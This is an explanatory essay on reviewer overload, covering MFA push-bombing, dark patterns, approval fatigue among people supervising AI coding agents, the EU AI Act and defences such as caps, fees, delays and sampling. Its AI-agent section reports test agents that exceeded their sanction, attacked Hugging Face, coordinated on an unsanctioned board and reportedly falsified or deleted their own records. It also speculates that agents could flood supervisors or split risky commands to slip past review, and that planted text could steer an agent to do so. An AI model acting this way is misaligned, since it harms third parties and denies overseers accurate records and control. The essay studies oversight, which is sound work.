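Many companies protect accounts with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second check as well as a password. When someone enters the password, the employee's phone displays a request to approve or deny the login. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger this request as often as they like. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency calls this "push bombing" or "MFA fatigue" in *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), and says that people may approve a request by accident or to stop the notifications.

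The default is safe, because a login does not go ahead unless someone approves it. But the employee has to refuse or ignore every request, since the attacker needs her to accept only one. Accepting is also the only response that reliably stops the requests.

Microsoft's *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022) reported that about 1% of users accept a simple request the first time they get one. The company later said that it was seeing around 6,000 of these attacks a day. If each request had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that a user would accept at least one of n requests would be:

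1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each request independently has a 1% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval is about 10% after 10 requests, 40% after 50 and 63% after 100. Real people are unlikely to follow this pattern. If the 1% are people who approve everything, sending more requests to everyone else achieves nothing. Annoyance could raise the chance of approval with each request, and suspicion could lower it.

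The 1% figure also means that attackers don't always need to wear anyone down. An attacker who has the passwords of 100 employees could send each of them a single request and have the same 63% chance that at least one accepts. Those employees would not be tired of the attacker's requests, but they would probably be used to approving their own several times a week, just after typing a password. Apps that make the user type a number from the login screen prevent most of these automatic approvals.

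In September 2022 an attacker used repeated login requests to break into the ride-hailing company Uber. According to Uber, he had probably bought a contractor's password on a criminal marketplace after malware infected the contractor's own device. Each time the attacker tried to log in, the contractor received a request on his phone to approve the login. The contractor did not approve the first requests, but eventually he accepted one. The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts and reached internal tools, including the company's messaging system, where he announced the breach to the staff. Uber said the attacker had downloaded some internal messages and information about invoices, but it had found no sign that he reached the systems that run its apps.

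The attacker claimed to security researchers that he had sent requests for more than an hour and then contacted the contractor on WhatsApp, posing as Uber's IT support. He said he told the contractor that the requests would stop only if he accepted one.

Until that message, nothing on the contractor's phone was false, since someone really was trying to log in to his account. If the attacker's version is right, the claim to be IT support made the breach a case of deception that worked through overload, like the seller's invented deadline. Uber's version doesn't mention the message, and we can't tell whether the contractor would have given in without it.

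### Shops and apps that keep asking

Companies also wear down their own customers, for example with the repeated social media prompts that European privacy regulators classify as overloading. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested how well such designs work. They offered nearly 2,000 American adults a paid identity-protection service and varied only the screens people had to click through to refuse it.

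- The control group chose between accepting and declining, and 11.3% accepted.
- A mild version labelled acceptance "recommended" and replaced the refusal button with "Other options". People who pressed that button could refuse only by choosing a statement that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. Acceptance rose to 25.8%.
- An aggressive version added further screens about identity theft, each of which held people for ten seconds before they could refuse again. It also asked a confusingly worded final question. Acceptance rose to 41.9%.

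The mild version mostly added pressure and inconvenience rather than false information. The aggressive version is harder to interpret because it combined pressure and inconvenience with misleading design. Having to wait ten seconds and refuse again takes time and patience but misleads nobody. The final question was whether people were sure they wanted to decline, and one of the answers was "No, cancel". Someone who pressed it thinking it would cancel the service was mistaken about what the button did.

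A second experiment tested the methods separately. Hiding important information about the price and asking trick questions, which are both deceptive, were two of the most effective. But obstruction, which makes refusing take more steps than accepting, also worked well, and it doesn't require people to believe anything false. Messages that urged people to act immediately made no difference.

Once a manipulative design was in use, the price of the service hardly mattered, as we would expect if many people were choosing the quickest way out without weighing the offer. Only the aggressive version made people angry, so a company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to stop at mild pressure.

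These experiments are better evidence about obstruction than about nagging. Participants saw the offer in a single sitting, and the extra screens contained new text as well as another chance to accept. An app that repeats an identical request every week for a year might get more people to accept, or fewer. Habituation makes people less likely to read the request, but whether they then press yes or no depends on which answer has become their habit.

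## People supervising AI agents

Most programmers who supervise AI agents habitually approve their requests. The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. In manual mode, the agent sends an approval prompt before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

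### What a supervisor sees

An approval prompt usually shows a single command, which takes a moment to read but can take much longer to check because the danger may not be visible in the text. In one case from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, adapted from the company's incident log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computer cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command would have looked reasonable to anyone reading it, and the user would have had to look up the job to find out whether it belonged to someone else.

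Suppose an agent sends its supervisor 30 requests an hour and each takes 30 seconds to check. That is 15 minutes of work, which she can fit around her other tasks. If she runs five such agents, she has 75 minutes of checking every hour, so she can check only 80% of the requests even if she does nothing else. By the afternoon she has seen hundreds of similar requests, nearly all harmless.

In manual mode, the agent waits until its supervisor answers, so the default outcome is safe. But waiting delays her own work, and she can change the default. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval prompts switched off.

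A person supervising an AI agent may switch off its approval prompts if there are too many. The damage from a harmful action then depends on how long she takes to respond, and the agent may act too fast for her to stop it.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

To test how well people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

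The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). An automated check blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the check had allowed.

Testers blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

A decline during the session explains only a small part of this result, even though the result looks like approval fatigue. Testers missed 910 commands, and if all of them had done as well as the early group, they would have caught only about 36 more (179 instead of 143).

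Most of the misses also came before any long run of prompts. If no group did better than 17%, the overall rate of 13.6% means that at most about 28% of testers had answered 50 prompts before the dangerous one, so at least two-thirds of the misses came from people who had answered fewer.

Some testers may have approved even the first prompt in the study without reading it, out of habit from approving thousands at work. Others may have read the command but not recognised the danger, in which case they were not overloaded and more time would not have helped. Showing the same commands to similar people, with plenty of time and instructions to look for danger, would help separate these explanations.

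The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so any tester who assumed that nothing there could do real harm was right. People may be more careful with their employer's database.

The drop from 17% to 5% may also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it placed the command at random. Suppose 80% of testers are careful and catch 20% of dangerous commands throughout the session, while the rest are hasty and catch 5% throughout. Early in the session, the group catches 17%. If only the hasty testers get through 50 prompts, the rate then drops to 5%, although nobody has become less careful. Random placement would make this explanation much less likely.

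Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It built both the agent and the automated check, and it published the study while announcing that the check would replace manual approval as the default for most individual and team subscribers. A small flaw in the study's design would not explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the gap could be narrower among people protecting their own work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

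Harmful actions also get past human approval in real work. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose between manual approval and the automated check themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

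### Why people reject more plans than prompts

Whether the 97% approval rate reflects carelessness depends on how many prompts are dangerous. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objects only to danger approves 99.9% of commands, so 97% would be too low.

The rate has apparently risen from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have given them fewer reasons to refuse. Users had also been adding rules that allow routine commands without a prompt, so the remaining prompts should have been riskier on average. That makes the rise a little more worrying, though the two figures may cover different groups of users.

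People reject 39% of the plans in which Claude Code describes the work it intends to do, compared with 3% of its prompts. Anthropic presents this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which would be a good reason to ask them for fewer, larger decisions.

But a plan also contains more to disagree with. Suppose that a plan includes 16 separate choices, and that a user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, the same as for a prompt. The chance that she objects to at least one is:

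1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

The whole gap could therefore arise even if she examined each choice in the plan no more closely than she examines a prompt. She may also reject a plan because she prefers a different design, not because the plan is unsafe. Rejecting it also wastes little effort, because the work has not started.

Having more to dispute could keep people attentive. Someone who changes two plans in five learns that plans are worth reading, while someone who refuses three prompts in 100 learns that prompts are not. Plans also vary more than prompts do, so people probably habituate to them more slowly.

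An experiment could test this by putting the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a prompt for others. Even if more people caught it in the plan, they would still miss dangers that arise later. For example, a plan might have included the step "cancel the user's job", which is what the user wanted, but the agent made its mistake later, when it chose which job to delete.

### Paying people to check a reliable machine

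Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that better AI can make human oversight more expensive. According to Wharton's summary of their reasoning, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, people reviewing an AI system that rarely makes mistakes spend nearly all their effort on work that was already right, so their employer has to pay them more to keep checking.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) extends the argument with a simple model. The AI makes an error with probability p, and a worker who makes an effort catches the error with probability q. Suppose that the employer cannot see the effort and pays a bonus whenever the final output is right. Checking raises the worker's chance of earning the bonus by only p × q, so she will check only if:

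bonus × p × q ≥ cost of her effort

In the following example, with invented figures, checking an item costs her $1 of effort and catches 90% of errors.

| How often the AI is wrong | How much checking raises her chance of a bonus | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 percentage points | $11 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.9 percentage points | $111 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 percentage points | $1,111 |

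The employer has to pay this bonus for almost every item, because the AI gets almost every item right. As the error rate p approaches zero, the cost per item grows without limit. If an uncaught error costs $10,000 and the AI is wrong once in 1,000 times, checking an item prevents $9 of expected loss for $1 of effort. Checking is clearly worthwhile, but it would require a bonus of $1,111 per item, which no sensible employer would pay.

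Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational manager may delay adopting better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system to keep people alert. They also suggest that an AI with predictable weaknesses is easier to supervise, because reviewers know where to look.

The problem comes from paying only for accurate output. An employer who could observe the checking could pay for it directly. Many supervisors have other reasons to be careful. For example, a programmer loses her own files if her agent deletes them.

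*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports experimental evidence that people without a suitable reward for checking an AI's recommendations tended to accept them, even when their own judgement would have produced better results. Bonuses that varied with the AI's confidence improved the joint performance of people and AI, but they also increased mental workload, and participants completed fewer tasks.

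### A firm that reviewed less without obvious harm

He et al. looked for signs that poor supervision of AI was causing damage at the software firm whose output outgrew its reviewers' capacity. They followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the firm labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

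Although there was less human review, the share of pull requests that developers merged into the main code changed little, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature.

The automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or the changes people skipped may have been mostly safe. At least some of the remaining human review was careful. Changes written by AI drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

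But a high merge rate means little if reviewers have become more lenient. He and colleagues also estimate that bug-fix requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all requests. They cannot tell whether the extra fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones that AI had introduced.

People also have several chances to notice faulty code, through tests, user complaints or later repairs, but only one chance to catch a command that deletes the only copy of a database. The firm's experience is therefore better evidence about supervising the code an agent writes than about approving the commands it runs.

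### When many agents work together

The problem grows when one person supervises several agents that work with each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents are too numerous and act too fast for their overseers to follow. Reviewers start to trust the output too readily, approve requests by reflex and disengage. Eventually they may lose the skills they need to judge the work.

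Saturation can exist long before a failure gets through, so an organisation with no incidents may still have no effective oversight.

Using several agents also makes each decision harder to review. The reasons for an action may be spread across three agents' records, and the reviewer has to put them together. Checking every action separately may not help, because harm can come from a combination of steps that are each reasonable on their own. For example, one agent lists customers who haven't logged in for a year, a second archives the accounts on the list, and a third deletes archived accounts to save space. Some of the deleted accounts belong to customers who had paid for the following year.

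Reid and colleagues draw on existing research and did not measure saturation themselves. An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how much agent activity people might have to supervise. AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

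At one minute per item, a person would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read that material. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions in the attack, according to Fortune (2026), and said most of them led nowhere. Its staff still had to separate these from the actions that mattered. The company said AI agents sharply increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

The dates show how long it took OpenAI to recognise its own part:

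- *9 to 13 July.* The agents carried out the attack, by Hugging Face's dating.
- *16 July.* Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI contacted the company about it without realising that its own agents were responsible.
- *19 July.* OpenAI was investigating related activity on its own systems.
- *20 July.* OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details, learned that it had already done so and made the connection.

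Based on the dates in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI identified its agents 11 days after the attack began and a week after it ended. OpenAI acknowledged in a technical report that the behaviour behind the attack had appeared more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

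It is unclear whether overload caused the delay. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that the outside investigation also found that the agents had worked out how to falsify or delete their own records. A false record could mislead even a reviewer with unlimited time. OpenAI has since said that it will escalate alerts faster and pause some activity when it cannot resolve an alert quickly. That suggests slow handling was part of the problem, but the staff could have been slow because they had too many alerts, because they misread them or because nobody was responsible for them.

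### By-product, attack or an AI's own aim

Most of the documented overload among people who supervise AI is an unintended side effect of other goals. Claude Code shows users many prompts because its designers wanted them to stay in control, and the software firm's reviewers fell behind because its managers wanted more code.

An outsider could also overload a supervisor on purpose. Attackers already do this to people who approve logins, as the Uber contractor's case suggests. Someone could try the same through an AI agent by planting text on a web page that leads the agent to send its user hundreds of harmless requests and then a harmful one. Conklin and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to influence how many alerts an operator sees. But there appears to be no public record of anyone overloading an agent's supervisor this way.

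Most security tests of AI agents have not measured whether an attacker could make an agent exhaust its user. For example, in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, the testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios in which planted text might take over an agent. An attack counted as successful if it caused harm such as stolen data, financial fraud or captured passwords.

The third possibility is that an AI overloads its supervisor so that she fails to notice or stop something it is doing for its own ends. There seems to be no documented case of this. In its earlier account, written before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said it did not at the time see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice.

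The attack complicates that statement, because the agents did things nobody had told them to do. But they reportedly sent their messages to get past a hacking evaluation, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they sent 70,000 messages and files to wear out a reviewer. That many agents working on a shared problem would produce a lot of material anyway.

An agent might also learn to overload people without planning to. Suppose its developer rewards it in training for finishing tasks, and reviewers approve small requests more readily than large ones. Training could then favour agents that split one worrying command into ten that look routine. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it by giving an agent the same task under two reviewers, one who answers slowly and carefully and one who is visibly overworked. If the agent sent more requests, or riskier ones, only to the overworked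 reviewer, that would suggest that the task alone did not explain its behaviour.

### What EU law requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. An agent that writes ordinary software usually falls outside this category.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

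- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor how it is working
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too readily, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed these duties when it came into force on 27 July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

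Critics doubt that people can do what the law expects. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that overseers keep their skill through practice, and that AI is taking over the work that gives them this practice. A lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts may stop noticing what a contract leaves out. Experts can also trust a machine too much even when their skills are intact. In flight-simulator studies, professional pilots had error rates of around 55% in situations where they had the information to catch the automated system's mistake.

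Giving overseers a lighter workload would solve only part of the problem, because extra time will not help someone who has lost the skill to check the work, such as a lawyer who can no longer spot a missing clause. Overseers would also need regular practice at doing the task themselves.

The World Economic Forum article adds that a law can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that they will know when to. All of Anthropic's testers, for example, could have refused the dangerous command, but 86% approved it.

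Defenders of the EU AI Act can reply that Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to a system's risk, autonomy and setting, not a check of every output. A provider could comply by sending people fewer cases and giving them what they need to judge each one. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

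Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per person. A provider could supply a stop button and a warning about automation bias, and an employer could then give the overseer 400 cases a day. Whether that counts as effective oversight depends on how regulators and courts interpret the word "effectively" in the Act. European data protection regulators have said that a token human review does not satisfy their law's limits on fully automated decisions. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the machine and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. If regulators apply the same standard to the AI Act, an employer would have trouble defending a schedule that left reviewers no time to look at the data.

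## Defences and what each one costs

An employer whose overseer gets 400 cases a day could send her fewer or give her longer to act. He could also change what happens to the cases she doesn't reach, help her choose which ones to read, or buy software that reads some of them for her. All of these can help, but each has a drawback, often for people who did nothing to cause the overload.

### Fewer items

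Researchers post new papers on the website arXiv, usually before other experts have reviewed them, and volunteer moderators check the submissions. Writing a paper used to take so long that few people could submit many, and the moderators limited those people themselves. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that the site received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that these led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Since 1 October, nobody may submit more than two papers in a calendar month.

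Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the site's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) in a statement that a relatively small share of authors were submitting many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, good papers could wait for days or weeks.

Total submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, the first month of the author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too little to judge the cap by, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

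The total number of papers is also a poor guide to how much work the limit saves. Suppose 950 people send one paper each in a month and 50 send six each. Moderators need ten minutes for a paper from the first group and an hour for one from the second. A limit of two papers each per month cuts the number of papers from 1,250 to 1,050, or 16%, but cuts the moderators' work by 44%.

The limit also restricts honest authors who write a lot or are unlucky enough to have papers rejected. Rejected papers count towards the limit, as The Insider reports, because moderators have to spend time on them too.

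A limit per person works only if the office can identify each person. A co-authored paper counts only against the person who uploads it, and telescoper (2026), an astronomy blog, predicts that large collaborations will take turns. A group of ten could upload 20 papers a month without breaking the rule. Someone with no collaborators could invent some, though this has been harder since January, when the site began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one. Before that, an academic e-mail address was enough. The new requirement puts newcomers who don't know anyone in the field at a disadvantage.

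A shared cap does not depend on identity, but an attacker can fill it. If an office accepts the first 40 items each day, someone who sends 40 just after midnight shuts out everyone else. Drawing lots helps a little. If 120 people send one item each, each has a one-in-three chance of getting one of the 40 places. If an attacker adds 360 items, each person's chance drops to one in 12.

An office can also refuse a whole category. SocArXiv, a similar site for social science, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to ease the pressure on its moderators and give itself time to write a policy (Cohen, 2026). This shut out good papers as well as bad ones. The computer science section of arXiv has a narrower rule, which requires proof that review articles and position papers have been accepted elsewhere, according to The Decoder. This moves the checking to journals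 and conferences, which have their own problems with AI. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to one large AI conference in 2026.

Limits on the number of items can also make each item bigger. If an inventor may file only two patent applications, he has a reason to put more into each, and AI makes the extra pages easy to write. Limiting the contents as well is legally difficult. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule that allowed 25 claims per application as of right, with no more than five of them independent. Applicants challenged it in court, and the office withdrew it in 2009.

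Reducing the number of signals is much easier when senders aren't competing for attention. In a pilot on one ward at Boston Medical Center, Deborah Whalen and colleagues (2014) changed the default settings of heart monitors so that minor events no longer triggered a sound. Audible alarms fell from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000. Patients bear the risk that a silenced alarm would have mattered, and the pilot was too short and too small to reveal rare harm.

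### A price on attention

An office that doesn't want to refuse items can charge for them. In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006), Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed that strangers put up a small payment to send an e-mail. The recipient reads the message and then keeps the money or returns it.

Suppose the payment is $1. A researcher who writes to 20 colleagues, one of whom keeps the dollar, pays $1 in total. An advertiser who writes to 100,000 people, 95% of whom keep it, pays $95,000. The proposal relies on senders usually knowing better than recipients whether a message is worth reading, so those who expect to annoy people will send less. In the model, recipients can be better off than with a free, perfect filter, because a filter can only block a message, while the payment can compensate someone for reading one that mostly benefits the sender.

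This is a theoretical result, and the large e-mail services never adopted the scheme. Recipients might keep the money even when a message was useful. Public officials could hardly keep it without seeming to profit from their office. The payment also does little against a sender with a lot at stake. At a dollar a page, the seller of the manufacturing firm would have paid $4,000 to bury a clause that was worth far more to him.

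Another old proposal was to make the sender's computer do some work for each e-mail. It failed for a similar reason, because an amount of work that ordinary users' computers could handle was negligible for attackers with more machines.

Patent offices already charge by the size of an application, and applicants adapt. The European Patent Office charges for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. After it introduced a fee for extra claims in 2008, the number of claims fell, but applicants kept the same breadth of protection. In systems that charge for claims but very little for length, descriptions have grown longer for two decades.

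Naito's own scheme therefore counts several features together. For a patent application, these could be the numbers of claims, pages and cited references, each divided by the median for past applications in the same field. With equal weights, the score is:

S = max(1, claims) × max(1, pages) × max(1, references)

An application with twice the usual number of pages, claims and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the usual pages but a fifth of the usual claims and references scores 10. Without the minimum of 1, the second application would score 0.4, because its low numbers of claims and references would more than offset its extra pages.

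The office also caps the hours its examiners spend on review, for example at 100 a week, and carries unfinished work over to the next week. This protects the depth of each review even if the score is wrong. The queue can still grow, so the office has to control how many applications enter it. An applicant who exceeds the score threshold or a personal allowance has to pay extra for each application.

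In Naito's example, the applicant gives up time by showing identification, waiting in an office and showing it again at the end. If the basic wait is two hours and the score is eight times the threshold, the wait is 16 hours, which the applicant can split into several visits. Naito chose time because people's wealth differs enormously while everyone's day has 24 hours, but does not recommend the method as it stands. It mainly deters people who send many items of little value. If an application is worth 10,000 to someone whose time is worth 30 an hour, and the score is twice the threshold, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter them.

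To estimate how long the scheme would delay overload, Naito ran a simulation with 100,000 sets of assumed values. Volume grew by 10% to 27% a year and the work per item by 10% to 40%. With hiring and training alone, the load passed capacity in year 5 in the median run. Adding a limit per person and the score moved this to year 8. The median delay was three years, and the middle half of the runs showed delays of one to four years.

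The gain depends on how long the score keeps working, and there are no data on that because nobody has tried it. If applicants learn to get round the score within about six years, the scheme outlasts hiring alone in fewer than half of the simulation runs. The limit per person is more durable, and keeps the load within capacity for all 30 simulated years if the work per item doesn't grow. But in the main version, half of the demand in year 10 is still beyond what the office can review, and those applicants have to queue or go away.

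Fees are hardest on poorer applicants, since an amount that a large company would barely notice could keep out an independent inventor. Waiting is fairer in one respect, but it is harder on people who have disabilities, live far from an office or can't afford to miss work, and a company can hire people to wait. Waivers help if the office limits how many each person can have. Naito replies that overload is unfair too. Reviewers with no time to read may judge an application by the applicant's reputation, and nobody records the harm to unknown inventors.

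### More time

A delay gives people a chance to act before the harm happens, so it has to be longer than the time they take to respond. If a supervisor needs 15 minutes to notice and stop a bad deletion, holding every deletion for 20 minutes could save all the files, but holding them for 10 minutes would save none.

A delay doesn't add review capacity. If 120 items arrive each day and the office can review 40, making every item wait a week still leaves 80 unread each day. Delays therefore work better against fast or badly timed actions than against a load that is always too large.

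Stock exchanges have the longest experience of forced pauses, with mixed results. In *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin (1994) compared halts in single shares with periods when the price had moved as much but trading had continued. On the first full trading day after a halt, volume was 230% higher than after the matched periods, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The extra volatility faded within hours. This doesn't prove that halts unsettle the market, because exchanges often stop trading just before important news, which would have moved the price anyway.

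A pause can also hasten the selling it is meant to prevent. Traders who expect the market to close will try to sell first, which pushes the price towards the level that triggers the closure. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows in a model that volatility rises as prices approach the limit, and that having a limit makes prices more likely to reach that level.

This may have happened in China in January 2016. Under a new rule, trading stopped for 15 minutes if the main index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. On the first day, the index fell the remaining two points within minutes of the pause. The same thing happened three days later, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The authorities then suspended the rule. Prices might have fallen as far without it, but the gap between the two limits was so small that anyone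 still holding shares after the pause had good reason to sell quickly.

American exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall. This happened on four days in March 2020, and prices did not reach the next limit, a 13% fall, on any of them. A group of exchanges and trading firms later judged that the pauses had worked as intended, but it was assessing its own members' system, and nobody can say what would have happened without the pauses. Investors who need cash during a pause can't sell.

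The European Union also gives shoppers a pause by letting them cancel most online purchases within 14 days, which is long enough to spot a problem they missed under pressure. But the right helps only those who review their purchases. Jeff Sovern's 2014 survey of American sellers suggested that very few customers use such rights, perhaps because they are happy with what they bought or forget that they can cancel.

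A targeted delay is less disruptive than a general one. British banks may now hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Most customers notice nothing, but honest customers whose payments look odd may have to wait.

Making an action reversible is often better still, because work can continue. If an AI agent's deletions go to a folder that keeps everything for 30 days, its supervisor can recover a deleted database the next morning. The company pays for the storage and keeps data that it may have promised to erase. This defence doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as sending a confidential e-mail to the wrong customer.

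### A safer default outcome

Holding items until somebody reviews them stops harmful ones from getting through unread, but a long queue then delays everyone. Dietterich's complaint about delayed papers describes a case where a few senders took up most of the moderators' time. Those senders probably only wanted their papers posted, but an attacker could cause the same delay on purpose.

The office can reduce the damage from delay by making an applicant's rights independent of the decision date. Under Naito's scheme, a patent application gets its legal date when it arrives, so a rival who files later cannot gain priority over an inventor who is still waiting. The inventor still can't sell a licence until the patent is granted. Where the wait itself does the harm, as with an urgent court order, the office needs a separate, faster queue. It should assign cases to that queue by type of proceeding,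 since judging each one on its merits would take up the time it is trying to save.

Safe defaults also fail when the people they inconvenience can switch them off. Stopping for approval makes an AI agent safer only if users leave that setting on, and many users of Claude Code have told it not to stop. A looser default that people leave alone may protect them better. For example, an agent could carry out reversible actions without asking and wait for approval only before irreversible ones.

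### Better use of attention

Reviewers who can't read everything can choose what to read, but choosing also takes time. If a quick look takes one minute and a full review takes 12, sorting 120 items takes as long as ten full reviews. Sorting is worthwhile only if it helps reviewers find more harmful items than those ten reviews would have.

Grouping decisions can help in a similar way. In a two-week experiment with 237 people, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues (2019) delivered some participants' phone notifications in three batches a day. These participants felt more attentive and less stressed than people who received notifications as usual. People who received none were more anxious. The study measured how people felt, but not what they missed. Grouping can also hide how much reading a decision requires. Someone who approves 30 actions with one click makes fewer decisions, but has to read just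 as much to decide well.

Random sampling is the hardest method to game, because the sender can't know which items a person will read. It works well against someone who keeps sending harmful items. If a reviewer reads a third of what arrives, the chance that she sees at least one of five harmful items from the same sender is:

1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87%

But if the sender needs only one item to get past her, he has a two-in-three chance.

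Random checks may do more good by deterring misconduct than by catching it. Benjamin Olken (2007) tested deterrence in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. In some of them, officials raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% and told the villagers beforehand. Missing spending fell by about 8 percentage points. This is good evidence that people behave better when they expect a check, but these audits were certain, and an overloaded office can't check everything.

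Number matching removes most of the danger of carelessly approving a login. The login screen displays a number, and the employee has to type it into the app on her phone. If an attacker started the login, the number is on his screen, so she can't see it to copy it. About 1% of users accept a simple approval request straight away. If they typed a random two-digit number instead, about one request in 10,000 would succeed. After 100 requests, the attacker's chance of getting in would be about 1%, compared with 63% for simple approval.

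That estimate was calculated, not measured in real attacks. Number matching also doesn't protect an employee who types in a number because a caller has persuaded her that he works in IT. Every employee also spends a few extra seconds on each login.

Planted test items counter people's tendency to miss what they rarely see. Airport X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a weapon to the picture of a real bag, then tell the screener whether she caught it. Suppose a reviewer handles approval prompts, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Adding 20 realistic tests to every 1,000 requests raises the share she should refuse from 0.1% to about 2%. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, she should originally refuse only when the evidence is at least 999 times as likely to come from a dangerous request as from a harmless one. With the tests, that threshold falls to about 48 times. She will catch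 more real dangers but also refuse more harmless requests.

The tests also measure how well people are doing, which is otherwise hard to know. Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, used four months of such results from airport screeners and found that detection was worse in longer shifts with many bags, with the decline beginning within the first ten minutes. An airport could not have learned this from the real weapons its staff found, because there are too few of them.

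An office would need many tests to learn much about one reviewer. If she catches 40 out of 50, her true catch rate is probably between 69% and 91%. Each test also takes time from real items, and a reviewer who learns to recognise the tests may pass them while missing real problems.

### Automated filters and assistants

Unlike the people in these examples, software can read everything. The best evidence that it can save people work without lowering quality comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women either to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to one in which an AI system first rated each mammogram's risk. Two radiologists then read the riskiest mammograms, and one read the rest. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings by radiologists, who found about six cancers per 1,000 women,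 compared with five in the other group.

A person still looked at every image in that trial. The gain came from using second readings where they were most useful. An office that lets the software clear items alone saves more time, but nobody sees the software's mistakes.

Error rates vary widely by task. In Anthropic's test, the automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Naito cites studies in which programs for detecting AI-written text wrongly flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English speakers. Naito also cites findings that AI summaries of medical notes contained invented material in 1.5% of cases and left something out in 3.5%. A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, if it omits something that would have changed the meaning.

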